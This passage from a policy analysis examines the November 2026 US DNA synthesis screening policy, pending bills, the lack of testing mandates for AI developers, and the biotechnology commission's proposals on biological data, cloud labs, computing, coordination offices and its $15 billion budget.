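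Support for a law grew in 2026. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on June 3, called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter, published the full text and signatures in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the head of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and Tom Inglesby, another co-author of the 2024 reply. Jonas Sandbrink and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed.

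The letter avoids the dispute over how dangerous AI is by arguing that screening is worthwhile on any view of AI. It calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed". This approach helped such different people to agree, but their agreement does not extend to AI models, since the letter makes no demands of AI developers. The leaders of AI companies endorsed a duty that would fall on DNA manufacturers, some of which also signed.

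In September another House subcommittee, part of the Committee on Science, Space and Technology, held a hearing titled *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity: Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race*. The subtitle is close to how the commission frames the subject. The witnesses included Gigi Gronvall, a professor at Johns Hopkins.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued its replacement for the 2024 framework on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in Trump's order. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA),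 report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements take effect in stages, the last in October 2027.

The main change is verification, since suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the earlier system. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research training provider, says that NIST will now set standards and check the screening services against them, while the Department of Health and Human Services publishes a list of approved suppliers. NIST will also red-team the services and the suppliers. New benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

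The policy is effectively mandatory for researchers with federal grants. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

Reactions were favorable, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that someone could order many fragments from different suppliers, each too short to be screened, and join them. Gronvall pointed out that scientists can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in use.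 The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it.

A bigger gap is that the policy does not cover people without federal money. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will extend screening to all their customers. Many probably will, since a company that has already paid for a screening system can apply it to private orders at little extra cost. But a supplier with only private customers has no such reason to screen, and someone trying to avoid screening would go to one of those. In 2024, the four organizations had asked for universal coverage for much the same reason.

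Competition, the commission's preferred argument, supports a binding rule on DNA screening, although the commission's staff had mentioned it mainly as a reason to limit oversight. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the policy's preamble says that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Screening costs money, so a voluntary system rewards the companies that do least. Major US manufacturers have endorsed legislation covering the whole American market, which would make their domestic competitors bear the same costs.

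A law could also affect screening abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell in the United States, many might adopt the practice without a treaty. That would help with Gronvall's other objection, that the November policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins also sees obstacles, including gridlock in Congress and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it.

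### Whether Congress will act

Two bipartisan bills could close the gap, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Section 6 of the Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, also takes up part of the commission's recommendation. It would have the White House look for ways to consolidate biosecurity oversight and write a plan to make it more effective. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the first legislative step toward the single body the commission wanted.

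NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The June letter had asked Congress to act in the current session, so the timetable has slipped. Under NTI's plan, the Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. The November policy requires a review at least every four years. Binding rules could therefore stay more up to date than an executive policy, if the agencies met their deadlines.

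Whatever form the rules take, NIST needs money to carry them out. The policy makes the agency's duties "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Endy told *Science* that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time with no certainty of funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money under a law, but a law would be harder to abandon than a policy that the next president can revise.

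Experience with DNA screening mostly supports the four organizations. Voluntary screening produced the methods and led the largest companies to adopt them, but it did not cover companies that chose not to take part. After 17 years, many participants were themselves asking for a mandate.

### AI models remain without a mandate

No comparable duty applies to AI developers. The Congressional Research Service wrote on November 16, 2026 that Congress had enacted no law giving agencies broad authority over AI, including its use in biology. It added that the November policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on the developers of biological design tools or other AI models.

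In July 2026 the White House published a policy to stop high-risk life-science research. It covers plans to create certain dangerous biological agents from computer designs. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of models that could design such agents, unless the project involves a country or other entity of concern. The government therefore regulates the step from a design to a physical organism, but the four organizations also wanted safeguards before that step.

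DNA synthesis is arguably the right place to regulate. A design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, and a DNA supplier can check an order without knowing which AI model the customer used. The same check works against people who use foreign models or no AI at all. If Congress could pass only one of the two mandates, universal DNA screening would probably be the better choice.

However, screening has already missed some AI-designed sequences, and NTI wants NIST to test screening services against such sequences. To do that well, NIST would need to know what the best design tools can produce, and mandatory evaluations would be one way to find out.

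The staff's case for flexibility is stronger for AI models than for DNA screening. Screening services have had two decades to develop their methods. Tests of AI models are newer, and their results can be hard to interpret. For example, models that outperformed virologists on written questions did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks. If Congress wrote a particular test into law, that test might soon be useless.

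Testing could be both mandatory and flexible. Congress could require developers to have their most capable models tested for pandemic risks before release and let NIST choose the tests, much as ARI proposed for DNA. This would meet the main request of Hopkins and colleagues while keeping the speed and flexibility that the commission's staff wanted. It would be harder to decide what test result should stop a release, and neither group specified one in 2024.

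Some bills address related issues. According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI and includes measures against the unintended use of AI to develop biological and other threats. S. 4363 could direct the next federal biodefense threat assessment to examine the risks of engineering biology. This examination would resemble the intelligence assessments in the fourth AI paper.

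Any mandate would have to account for the academic groups that build many BDTs. A large AI company can pay for weeks of red-teaming, but a university laboratory with a few graduate students usually can't. If Congress exempted small developers, it would miss some of the tools that most worried the commission's staff in 2024. If it included them without providing free testing, it could discourage useful and harmless research. An independent group of the kind staff proposed could do the testing if Congress funded it and required developers of the riskiest tools to use it.

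## Biological data, automated laboratories and computing for AI

The commission wrote little about testing AI models for biology and a great deal about their training data. It regards data as the main limit on the field. In the final report, it asked Congress for about $2 billion over five years to collect biological data, standardize it and make it easier to find, plus several billion more for research centers and ambitious scientific projects. Biosecurity organizations support much of this but worry that a small part of the data could help someone design a pandemic virus, while the commission worries more about China getting the data.

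### Why data is the bottleneck

Models of proteins or cells need measurements that someone has to make in a laboratory, whereas chatbot developers could start with text that people had already posted online. A measurement of how fast an enzyme works is nearly useless to a model without the temperature and acidity at which it was taken. NSCEB therefore follows NIST in counting descriptions of how measurements were made as part of the data.

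The United States has plenty of biological data, and the commission mostly criticizes how it is organized. Universities, companies and agencies each use their own system, as do individual laboratories within the same institution. According to the commission, answering a single question might take months, if the information exists at all. The National Center for Biotechnology Information, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), runs one of the world's most comprehensive collections of genomic data. Training an AI model requires using its several databases together, but they were not designed for that. The Joint Genome Institute at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a program that the commission calls exemplary, but it covers only a small part of the data on communities of microbes.

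Other data does not exist yet. For example, researchers have barely studied most of the estimated 800 million to 1 billion specimens in American natural history collections. Databases also need upkeep. In their interim report, the commissioners said they planned to catalog public, private and unpublished government datasets and recommend ways to promote "sustained access" to the useful ones.

Hopkins and colleagues agreed that AI tools trained on too little data, or on poor data, would be inaccurate. They also cited research suggesting that the performance of some biological design tools may depend on a model's size and training method as well as on the amount of data. More data therefore does not guarantee a better model, and section 4.1 of the final report has no estimate of how much a given amount would help. The commission's best evidence for the value of biological data is still AlphaFold,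 which was trained on a well-documented collection.

### What the commission wanted to build

Staff listed several ideas for data and computing in January 2024. The commissioners kept some, merged or dropped others, and added new ones. The costs below come from the funding table at the end of NSCEB's final report.

| Idea in January 2024 | Final report, April 2025 | Agency | Cost over five years |
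|---|---|---|---|
| Central office to collect and standardize biological data | Web of Biological Data (4.1a) | Department of Energy | $700 million |
| Part of the same idea | Standards for AI-ready data (4.1b) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $890 million |
| None | Sequencing Public Lands Initiative (4.1c) | Department of the Interior | $355 million |
| National network of cloud labs | Same (4.1d) | National Science Foundation | $80 million |
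| Dedicated high-performance computing | No separate proposal; access to supercomputers through six Centers for Biotechnology (4.3a) | Department of Energy | $1.2 billion for the centers |
| Pilot of a national AI research resource for biotechnology | None | – | – |
| None | Grand challenge to make biology predictable to engineer (4.3b) | Executive Office of the President | $5 billion |
| None | Grand challenge on scaling up biomanufacturing (4.3c) | Executive Office of the President | $490 million |

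The Web of Biological Data began as a staff proposal, in the fourth AI paper, for Congress or the President to set up a central office that would require agencies to coordinate, collect, manage and store high-quality biological data. The commissioners proposed a computer system instead. One of the Department of Energy's National Laboratories would run the system, store new datasets and connect it to those that other agencies already keep. Researchers would get a single entry point, common formats and software for analysis. The laboratory would test the system on existing datasets for about two years, then start connecting it to all existing biological data from federally funded sources.

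The commissioners wanted NIST to define "AI-ready" data, because a single entry point is not much use if the datasets behind it can't be combined. At a minimum, researchers would have to make their data available within a year of collecting it, through an application programming interface (a way for one program to request data from another). They would also have to supply the raw measurements, all the controls and outputs, and descriptions that a computer can read. The data would have to be in a form that others could put on a common scale with other datasets.

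NIST would have two years to write the definition and check that it does not burden researchers unduly, then three years to put it into practice. The commissioners wanted to require it through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and only for large datasets. That regulation governs contracts, but university researchers get most of their federal money as grants, so NIST would also need the cooperation of the agencies that award grants. A 2026 bill, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, may avoid this problem. According to NSCEB's press release *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), the bill would create minimum requirements for qualified federally funded research.

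The standards would cost more than the Web itself, but NIST would also write standards for biomanufacturing and biosafety and develop better instruments for measuring living systems. The commission gives two different figures for the cost. In Appendix C, NSCEB asks for $640 million, with $20 million a year for two years and $200 million a year for the next three. In the funding table it asks for $890 million, the figure it used in its overall total. NSCEB doesn't explain the $250 million difference in either appendix.

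The commission proposed a new Sequencing Public Lands Initiative, under which the Department of the Interior would sequence the genomes of animals, plants, fungi and bacteria. The department would start with five national parks, add twenty more, and then move on to forests and other federal land. The commission compares this to the discovery of penicillin, which came from a fungus that makes the antibiotic for its own survival. Organisms in Yellowstone's hot springs might have equally useful adaptations.

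The initiative would mostly produce genetic sequences, however, and scientists already have billions of protein sequences. They know much less about what the proteins do, which the commission calls a "critical gap". Sequences from unusual organisms would add variety to the training data, but they would be more useful if researchers also measured how the proteins behave.

### One search, with and without the Web

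Suppose a researcher wants to train a model to predict which enzymes can survive the heat of an industrial process. This example follows the steps in a diagram that NSCEB drew to explain its plan.

Today the researcher starts by searching for data by hand. Protein sequences might come from the National Center for Biotechnology Information and the Joint Genome Institute, and measurements of heat resistance from published papers and colleagues. The researcher then cleans the data by deleting duplicates, working out which entries describe the same enzyme under different names, and writing to laboratories that did not record the acidity.

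Combining the datasets is harder still. One laboratory may have recorded the temperature at which half of the protein unfolds, and another how active the enzyme was after an hour at 60°C. These are different quantities, so before training starts, the researcher has to find a reliable way to relate them, set up the model to treat them separately, or discard one dataset.

Under the commission's system, agencies would do much of this work in advance. Federally funded laboratories would record their results in NIST's format, and agencies would connect the datasets to the Web of Biological Data. The researcher would search all of them at once for heat resistance, check how complete each one was, and download the best. The data would include raw measurements and controls, so the researcher could recalculate the results on a common scale.

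Researchers would still have to clean older data unless an agency paid someone to convert it, and no standard can turn one kind of measurement into another after it has been made. The requirement would also cover only large datasets, and many measurements of individual enzymes come from small experiments. If nobody had tested enzymes from hot springs, the Web would help the researcher discover that sooner but would not supply the missing data.

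The commission's other data proposals are meant to address that last problem. The public lands project could supply the sequences of enzymes from Yellowstone, and the researcher could then pay a cloud lab to make the enzymes and test them at different temperatures. The results would be added to the Web for other researchers to use.

### Cloud labs

NSCEB defines a cloud lab as a physical laboratory with automated equipment that scientists program and control remotely, often for a fee. People still do some of the work in most cloud labs, unlike in a fully autonomous laboratory.

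Automated laboratories are useful for AI mainly because a robot can repeat a procedure thousands of times in the same way. Staff wrote in the fourth AI paper that cloud labs could standardize data collection, accelerate autonomous experiments, and give researchers access to equipment they could not afford. They suggested that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy establish a network of these labs. The commissioners recommended that the National Science Foundation alone do this. It would survey the existing cloud labs, fund at least two new ones, and later fund at least three more.

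The $80 million budget looks too small for this plan. Divided among five new laboratories, it comes to $16 million each, with nothing left for the survey or for connecting the existing laboratories. The grants would have to cover operating costs as well as construction, and the commission describes the equipment and specialized staff as expensive. Universities, companies or user fees might cover part of the cost, but the recommendation does not include a plan for any of these.

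A bill with the same purpose, the Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act, was before both chambers in 2026.

### Computing, centers and grand challenges

Training a large model also takes a lot of computing power, and in 2024 the commission's staff suggested two ways to provide it. The Department of Energy could build a high-performance computing cluster for AIxBio or convert an existing one. The National Science Foundation could run a pilot program offering biologists computing, models and data in a safe environment, like the general AI pilot the Biden administration had started.

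Neither idea became a separate recommendation. NSCEB acknowledges in section 4.3 that the country lacks computing power for biotechnology, and it proposes the Centers for Biotechnology to address this. Congress would create six centers within the 17 National Laboratories, each with its own specialty. Outside researchers could use the centers' supercomputers and other expensive instruments, as they already can at the Department of Energy's five centers for nanoscale science. The $1.2 billion works out to $40 million a year for each center, which would have to cover buildings, instruments and research as well as computing.

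Dropping the dedicated computing proposals may have been a mistake. Hopkins and colleagues had supported both because the most advanced models were becoming too expensive for most university laboratories and young companies to train. If only large companies can afford the computing, they will get much of the benefit of the public data. But the Department of Energy already has some of the world's most powerful computers, and it could give biologists more time on them without waiting for six new centers. Hopkins and colleagues wanted access to depend on safety conditions covering projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

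The final report has no separate recommendation for three more of the 2024 ideas: the AIxBio consortium, the international working group, and the "sandbox" for testing defense uses of AI in biology. Other proposals may include parts of them. For example, the commissioners proposed $50 million for agreements with other countries to share biological data on reciprocal terms.

The most expensive addition was the grand challenge to make biology "predictably engineerable". An electrical engineer can usually design a circuit and expect it to work, while a biologist who designs a microbe often has to build and test many versions. In Appendix D, the commission divides the problem into four parts:

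- working out how an organism's genes produce its physical characteristics
- developing tools that edit genes more precisely
- building a "digital twin" of a cell, a computer model that predicts what the real cell will do
- finding early signs of whether a biological process will work at industrial scale

The digital twin would depend most on AI. The appendix also lists 18 smaller research topics. Only two are directly about AI models, but several others, such as faster automated data collection, would supply data for such models.

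The commission wanted to tie part of the funding for this work to results. Every selected team would receive some money at the start, teams that reached milestones would receive more, and whoever solved a challenge would win a large award. This method suits problems with a clear test of success. Protein folding had one, but a digital twin of a cell does not yet, because a model could predict a cell's growth well and its response to a drug badly. Program managers would have to decide which predictions count, and a team might then build a model that does well on those and little else.

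The price is also hard to assess. NSCEB asks for at least $5 billion, about two and a half times the cost of all four data proposals together, and warns that less might not be enough. Section 4.3 does not break the sum down by component, and the commission deliberately left it to the agencies to decide who would fund what. It gave much more detail for the second challenge, on moving biological products from the laboratory to the factory, including yearly budgets and four suggested lead agencies, although that challenge has less to do with AI.

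### Who should have access to the data

The commission mainly fears losing biological data to China. It says Beijing uses open data from around the world, including the United States, but keeps its own data closed. In its interim report, the commission cited BGI Group, a Chinese company that has worked with the country's military and gathered massive amounts of genetic information around the world during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the commission, the Chinese government can use such data to link people to their genetic information and learn which diseases they are prone to, and military researchers could use it to study how to enhance soldiers' performance.

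In section 4.2, the commissioners asked Congress to check how well two measures from 2024 were working: an executive order restricting bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries, and a law that bars data brokers from passing such data to foreign adversaries. Congress would question the responsible officials and add new powers if necessary. The funding table lists no cost for this work. Congress would also keep reviewing which data counts as sensitive. Scientists once thought that data on gut microbes was harmless, for example, but later found that it could identify individuals.

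These measures protect data about people. The commission defines sensitive biological data as data that could be used to identify a person or a group. A dataset showing which mutations help a virus evade the immune system identifies nobody, so it would fall outside the definition. In a separate passage on security for the Web, the commissioners also mention trade secrets, such as manufacturing conditions, but they describe most data on microbes as already open.

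The four biosecurity organizations were worried about data on dangerous viruses. Hopkins and colleagues supported collecting and standardizing biological data in general, but were concerned about new datasets on properties such as transmissibility and immune evasion, which automated laboratories might one day produce by running thousands of experiments. Someone could train a model on the results and use it to design a more dangerous virus. Hopkins and colleagues wanted controlled access to such data, and noted that the Congressional Research Service had suggested in 2023 that Congress consider it.

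The AI-designed bacteriophages strengthen their argument. Anyone with the right skills can train the open-source model further, so leaving plant and animal viruses out of its training data is a weak safeguard if that data is free to download.

Restrictions on virus data would also slow vaccine developers and researchers who forecast dangerous variants, because they need data on how viruses change and might have to apply for every dataset. Much of the existing data is already public and cannot be recalled. For these reasons Hopkins and colleagues were right to request restrictions on only a few kinds of newly generated data.

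Hopkins and colleagues were more demanding about cloud labs. These labs reduce the skill a person needs to run an experiment, and companies were developing AI "copilots" that would let users instruct the labs in ordinary language. Customers send biological samples straight to the lab, which had few ways to verify what was in them. Before the national network opened, or at the latest when it did, Hopkins and colleagues wanted rules requiring cloud labs to check who their customers were, verify samples, and keep records of users and completed experiments. They also wanted strong rules in place before anyone used lab experiments to validate models that predict how a pandemic virus would behave.

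Customer checks and records should be fairly easy to introduce. DNA suppliers already verify many of their customers, and a cloud lab receives its instructions through software, so it can save them. Testing the contents of every tube would be much harder, so a laboratory could start with samples from unfamiliar customers and with orders that involve human or animal viruses.

The final report addresses only part of this. NSCEB promises to build security and access controls into the Web from the beginning, make them "proportionate to the sensitivity of the data", and decide most of them case by case. It does not mention a special category for pandemic risks. The recommendation on cloud labs does not mention customers, samples or records, although security was part of the staff's 2024 case for these labs. The biosecurity entity proposed in section 4.4 could write such rules later, but Congress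 could fund the labs without creating the entity.

The commission and the biosecurity organizations describe different dangers, and a control that works against one may not work against the other. Excluding users in China would not stop an American who wanted to make a weapon. Checking each user's identity might not stop a foreign intelligence service, because it can recruit a researcher who has a good reason to see the data. The Web would need both kinds of control for its most dangerous data.

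### The Web of Biological Data Act of 2026

On June 11, 2026, two of the commissioners, Senators Young and Padilla, introduced a bill to create the Web. Senators Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) and Andy Kim (Democrat, New Jersey) joined them. Representatives Matt Van Epps (Republican, Tennessee) and Jake Auchincloss (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced a matching bill in the House. Auchincloss hoped that better data would help researchers understand schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, where progress has been slow.

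The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* would give the Secretary of Energy 180 days to choose a National Laboratory by competition. The laboratory's director would send Congress a plan for the Web of Biological Data within one year, test a first version on a few types of data within two, and open a full version to American researchers within five. The full version would have to connect to any database that holds federally funded data and keep the data it stores itself in a format suitable for training AI models.

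The 2024 proposal called for an office that could require agencies to cooperate, but the bill does not include that power. The director could sign data-sharing agreements with other agencies and would have to "work with" them to acquire data, but the agencies would have no duty to agree. An agency that wanted to keep control of its database could delay the project considerably.

The bill is more specific about access than the final report is. The Web would have several tiers of security based on the sensitivity of the data, with the stated aim of preventing misuse. The director would consult federal biosecurity agencies, and the twelve-member advisory board would include at least one expert on biosecurity research. Four of the other seats would go to industry. These provisions are the closest the commission's program has come to what Hopkins and colleagues requested. But the bill does not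 define the tiers or mention pathogens, so the director would make the most important decisions.

The Secretary would also limit access for adversarial countries and for countries that do not share their own data in return. This might achieve less than its sponsors hope, because the Web would often connect users to databases that already exist, and a researcher in Beijing who could not log in to the Web could still go directly to any that remained open. The restriction would mainly deny excluded users newly stored data and the convenience of having everything in one place.

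A single entry point could also attract hackers. The bill would require regular outside assessments of the Web's cybersecurity. In September, Starks (2026) reported in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber* that a bipartisan group had proposed another bill, which would have the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, strengthen protection for biotechnology companies and sensitive genomic data. Biotechnology is not separately designated as critical infrastructure, although the commission had recommended that Congress make sure the existing designations cover it.

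The bill would authorize $500 million over five years, less than the $700 million the commission asked for in its final report. It would provide $340 million for the first three years, including $30 million for research on managing biological data, and then $80 million a year for two years. NSCEB's fact sheet *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) describes the $80 million a year as money to continue building and sustaining the Web, and gives no end date. The bill has no funding after the fifth year, so Congress would have to renew the funding just as the full version of the Web opened.

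Neither bill seems to have progressed. The Senate version, S. 4770, went to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, according to the U.S. Senate's record. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that H.R. 9307 went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced. *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science bills, lists no later action in the Senate. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress first passes them or adds them to a larger bill. The sponsors could reintroduce them, but the commission will have closed by then.

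Parts of the idea could advance without the bill. A defense authorization act has given the Defense Department a separate duty on biological data. In July, NSCEB reported that House appropriators had encouraged NIH to assess whether a shared platform could link AI-ready biomedical datasets and the AI models trained on them. NIH already runs the National Center for Biotechnology Information, so it might be able to connect its own databases sooner than the Department of Energy could build a new system for the whole government. Connecting only NIH's databases would leave out most of the agricultural, environmental and industrial data that the commission also wants.

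## Proposed offices and the $15 billion request

At least four agencies would share the commission's data and laboratory projects. Nobody in the federal government was responsible for coordinating them, and the commissioners put that problem first in their final report.

### Who was in charge of biotechnology

NSCEB describes a "jumble of strategies, investments, and committees" in which agencies treat research, regulation, manufacturing and training as separate subjects. It concludes that government is the "weak link" among industry, universities and the state. Congress had made better arrangements for other technologies, providing for a White House coordination office for quantum research in 2018 and one for AI in a law that took effect in January 2021.

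The federal government already had some coordination on biotechnology. In a 2022 order, the Biden White House told the national security adviser to coordinate the executive branch's work on it. A 2022 law also provided for an interagency committee on engineering biology. In March 2024, ExecutiveGov reported on a National Bioeconomy Board led by the White House science office and the Departments of Defense and Commerce, with members from nine other agencies.

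The commissioners knew that such efforts existed, but argued that they had generally not kept pace with the science and that none had given a senior official the job of overseeing and advocating for biotechnology. That complaint is narrower and more convincing than the one about a jumble, because a national security adviser also has wars to deal with, and no one person is accountable if a board with three chairs achieves little.

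The complaint became stronger on March 14, 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, less than four weeks before the final report came out. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *President Trump Revokes 2022 EO on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing*, quote the White House's explanation that the order had "funneled Federal resources into radical biotech and biomanufacturing initiatives". The order had lasted two and a half years. Agencies can't plan a long data project around an order that can be revoked that soon, which is a good reason to put an office in law.

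### The National Biotechnology Coordination Office

The commission's main remedy is a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. The President would appoint its director, who would be the principal adviser on biotechnology and manage a small staff and a committee of agency officials. The office would write a national strategy, assess security implications, guide long-term research and simplify regulation. It would also run a consortium of companies and universities for economic development. This consortium is the final report's closest equivalent to the AIxBio consortium of 2024, but it has no particular focus on AI.

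The commissioners wanted the director to hold a second post in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the President's budget, and to oversee biotechnology spending from there. Agencies could ignore the director's strategy if the director had no control over spending.

The commissioners did not mention AI in their list of the office's duties, but the bill that would create the office, the U.S. Senate's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* (2025), does include AI-related duties. The office would propose research priorities, particularly where biotechnology meets AI, and coordinate standards that make biological data usable by AI. Agencies would develop AI tools for biology and, where appropriate, give researchers secure access to high-performance computing. The national strategy would include an inventory of every federal database that holds biological data, which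 would be a useful first step toward the Web of Biological Data.

These proposals all concern using AI rather than checking it. The office would coordinate strategies on biosafety and biosecurity, but it could not require a developer to test a model.

The bill also gives the director less influence over budgets than the commissioners wanted, since the director could only advise OMB on tracking and adjusting agencies' spending. It is firmer on regulation. If agencies could not agree on a clear route to market for a type of product, OMB would have to negotiate an agreement and oversee any changes to the rules. The bill has no similar way to settle a dispute about biosecurity, and it would not create the separate biosecurity entity that the commission wanted. If Congress passed only this bill, biosecurity would be one of many duties held by a White House director who also promotes biotechnology.

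### Officials, analysts and experts

The commissioners proposed several other changes to how the government organizes and staffs its work on biotechnology.

| Proposal | Cost over five years | Role in AI-enabled biology |
|---|---|---|
| National Biotechnology Coordination Office (1.1a) | $32 million | No AI duty in the report; research priorities and data standards in the bill |
| Senior official in each relevant agency (1.2a) | $0 | None specified |
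| Office of Global Competition Analysis (1.3a) | $150 million | Comparing the United States with its rivals in AI and biotechnology |
| Defense Department factories, purchasing and training (3.2) | $1.012 billion | None in the five recommendations |
| Training and expert staff for agencies and Congress (5.1) | $223 million | None in the three recommendations, though the staff could advise on AI |

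The senior officials would rank at about assistant secretary level and be their agencies' main contacts with the coordination office. Because the cost is $0, the commissioners seem to have expected existing officials, who may already be busy, to take on the work. In August 2026, two House members introduced the BEDROCK Act, which would give the Department of Commerce such an official, but only for biomanufacturing.

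The Office of Global Competition Analysis has the clearest connection to AI. It grew out of a staff suggestion in the fourth AI paper to compare the US with its adversaries. The commissioners widened the comparison to all critical technologies, including AI and quantum computing, and took the office's design from a 2023 Senate bill, the Global Technology Leadership Act. They dropped the link to oversight, which Hopkins and colleagues had criticized.

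Analysts in this office would combine classified, public and commercial information on research, industrial policy and dependence on foreign suppliers, so they could investigate whether American or Chinese biological AI models are better, which the commission never established. The office would also keep a "strategic foresight library" of datasets and past exercises, and run a platform where thousands of government scientists could make forecasts. The platform would also be suitable for tracking dangers from AI, though the commissioners did not propose this. For example, scientists could forecast when an AI model will first design a working bacteriophage that differs greatly from any known virus.

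The five recommendations in section 3.2 mostly aim to make the Defense Department a better customer. The department would help companies build factories, commit to buying products, and change technical specifications that exclude biotechnology. None would create a management office, although NSCEB names the department among those that could give biotechnology more senior leadership. Congress has since addressed the department's structure in the defense authorization acts.

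The proposals on expertise matter more for oversight than their cost suggests. NSCEB notes that recent Supreme Court rulings may leave agencies less freedom to interpret broad laws, so Congress has to write more precise ones. Yet staffing at the Congressional Research Service fell by 29 percent between 1985 and 2017, and most of the service's reports contain no technical assessment. The commission wanted 50 more scientists and engineers for the technology office of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which would roughly double that office's technical staff. It also wanted a science adviser's office for Congress and a standing commission on the ethics of new technology. Drafting any law on testing biological AI models, and judging whether the tests work, would require this kind of expertise.

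### Where the $15 billion would go

The funding table in Appendix H adds up to $15.142 billion over five years, or about $3 billion a year. Eight of the 49 recommendations account for three quarters of the total.

| Recommendation | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Grand challenge to make biology predictable to engineer (4.3b) | $5.000 billion | 33.0% |
| Centers for Biotechnology (4.3a) | $1.200 billion | 7.9% |
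| Independence Investment Fund for startups (2.2a) | $1.065 billion | 7.0% |
| Safe, secure and responsible biotechnology (4.4a) | $1.040 billion | 6.9% |
| Standards for AI-ready data (4.1b) | $0.890 billion | 5.9% |
| Factories for testing production before commercial launch (2.3a) | $0.800 billion | 5.3% |
| Factories for defense products (3.2a) | $0.762 billion | 5.0% |
| Web of Biological Data (4.1a) | $0.700 billion | 4.6% |
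| The other 41 recommendations | $3.685 billion | 24.3% |

The $15 billion total is inexact. Sixteen recommendations are listed at $0, including one to restore an immediate tax deduction for research spending, which would need no appropriation but would reduce federal revenue. The investment fund might also spend much of its money on technologies other than biotechnology. Vice chair Michelle Rozo told BioCentury that the commission wanted to reserve part of the fund for biotechnology but did not think all of it had to be.

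The share for AI depends on what counts as AI work. A narrow count includes the four proposals on data and cloud labs (4.1a to 4.1d) and the agreements to share biological data with other countries (6.1d). A wider count adds the Centers for Biotechnology, because researchers would use the centers' supercomputers. The widest adds the whole grand challenge on engineering biology.

| Lines counted | Sum, in millions of dollars | Share of total |
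|---|---|---|
| 4.1a–d and 6.1d | 700 + 890 + 355 + 80 + 50 = 2,075 | 13.7% |
| The same, plus 4.3a | 2,075 + 1,200 = 3,275 | 21.6% |
| The same, plus 4.3b | 3,275 + 5,000 = 8,275 | 54.6% |

The widest count is too high, since much of the grand challenge would pay for laboratory biology. Of the challenge's four parts, the digital twin of a cell depends most on AI. If it received a quarter of the challenge's $5 billion, AI-related work would total about $4.5 billion, or 30 percent of the request. This is only a rough estimate, because the commission did not divide the $5 billion this way.

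The only large budget line for safety is the $1.04 billion for recommendation 4.4a, which is about 7 percent of the total and half the narrow count for AI. Adding the lines for intelligence on adversaries ($200 million), wargames ($200 million), screening of foreign investment ($75 million) and international norms ($50 million) raises the total for safety and security to $1.565 billion, or about 10 percent of the request. Most of the additional money would protect the United States from foreign governments rather than from badly designed AI models.

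The new biosecurity entity would cost more than 30 times as much as the coordination office. That is a serious sum for safety, so safety was not an afterthought for the commissioners, even though none of the money comes with a duty on AI developers.

### The case for a central office and new money

For AI-enabled biology, the best argument for a central office is that data from different agencies has to be compatible. NIST can write a common format but cannot make other agencies adopt it, while a White House office with influence over budgets might be able to.

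A central office could also help companies whose products fall under several regulators. The Senate bill would let them ask a question through one website and get a single, coordinated answer.

NSCEB reports that venture capitalists will fund the development of a product and private equity firms will fund the expansion of a proven one, but companies struggle to raise money in between. Bankruptcies among biotechnology companies reached a ten-year high in 2023. The investment fund and the test factories are meant to fill this funding gap.

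Another reason data needs public money is that few companies will pay to standardize a public database, since doing so would help their competitors as much as themselves. The commission also argues that spending now would avoid a much larger rescue later, like the one Congress approved for semiconductor factories in 2022.

### Duplication and budget cuts

A new office could duplicate existing ones. The White House already has a science office and a National Security Council, and the committee from the 2022 law overlaps with the one in the Senate bill. The bill defines its interagency committee by citing section 10403(a)(1), which is not in the bill but matches the numbering of the 2022 law.

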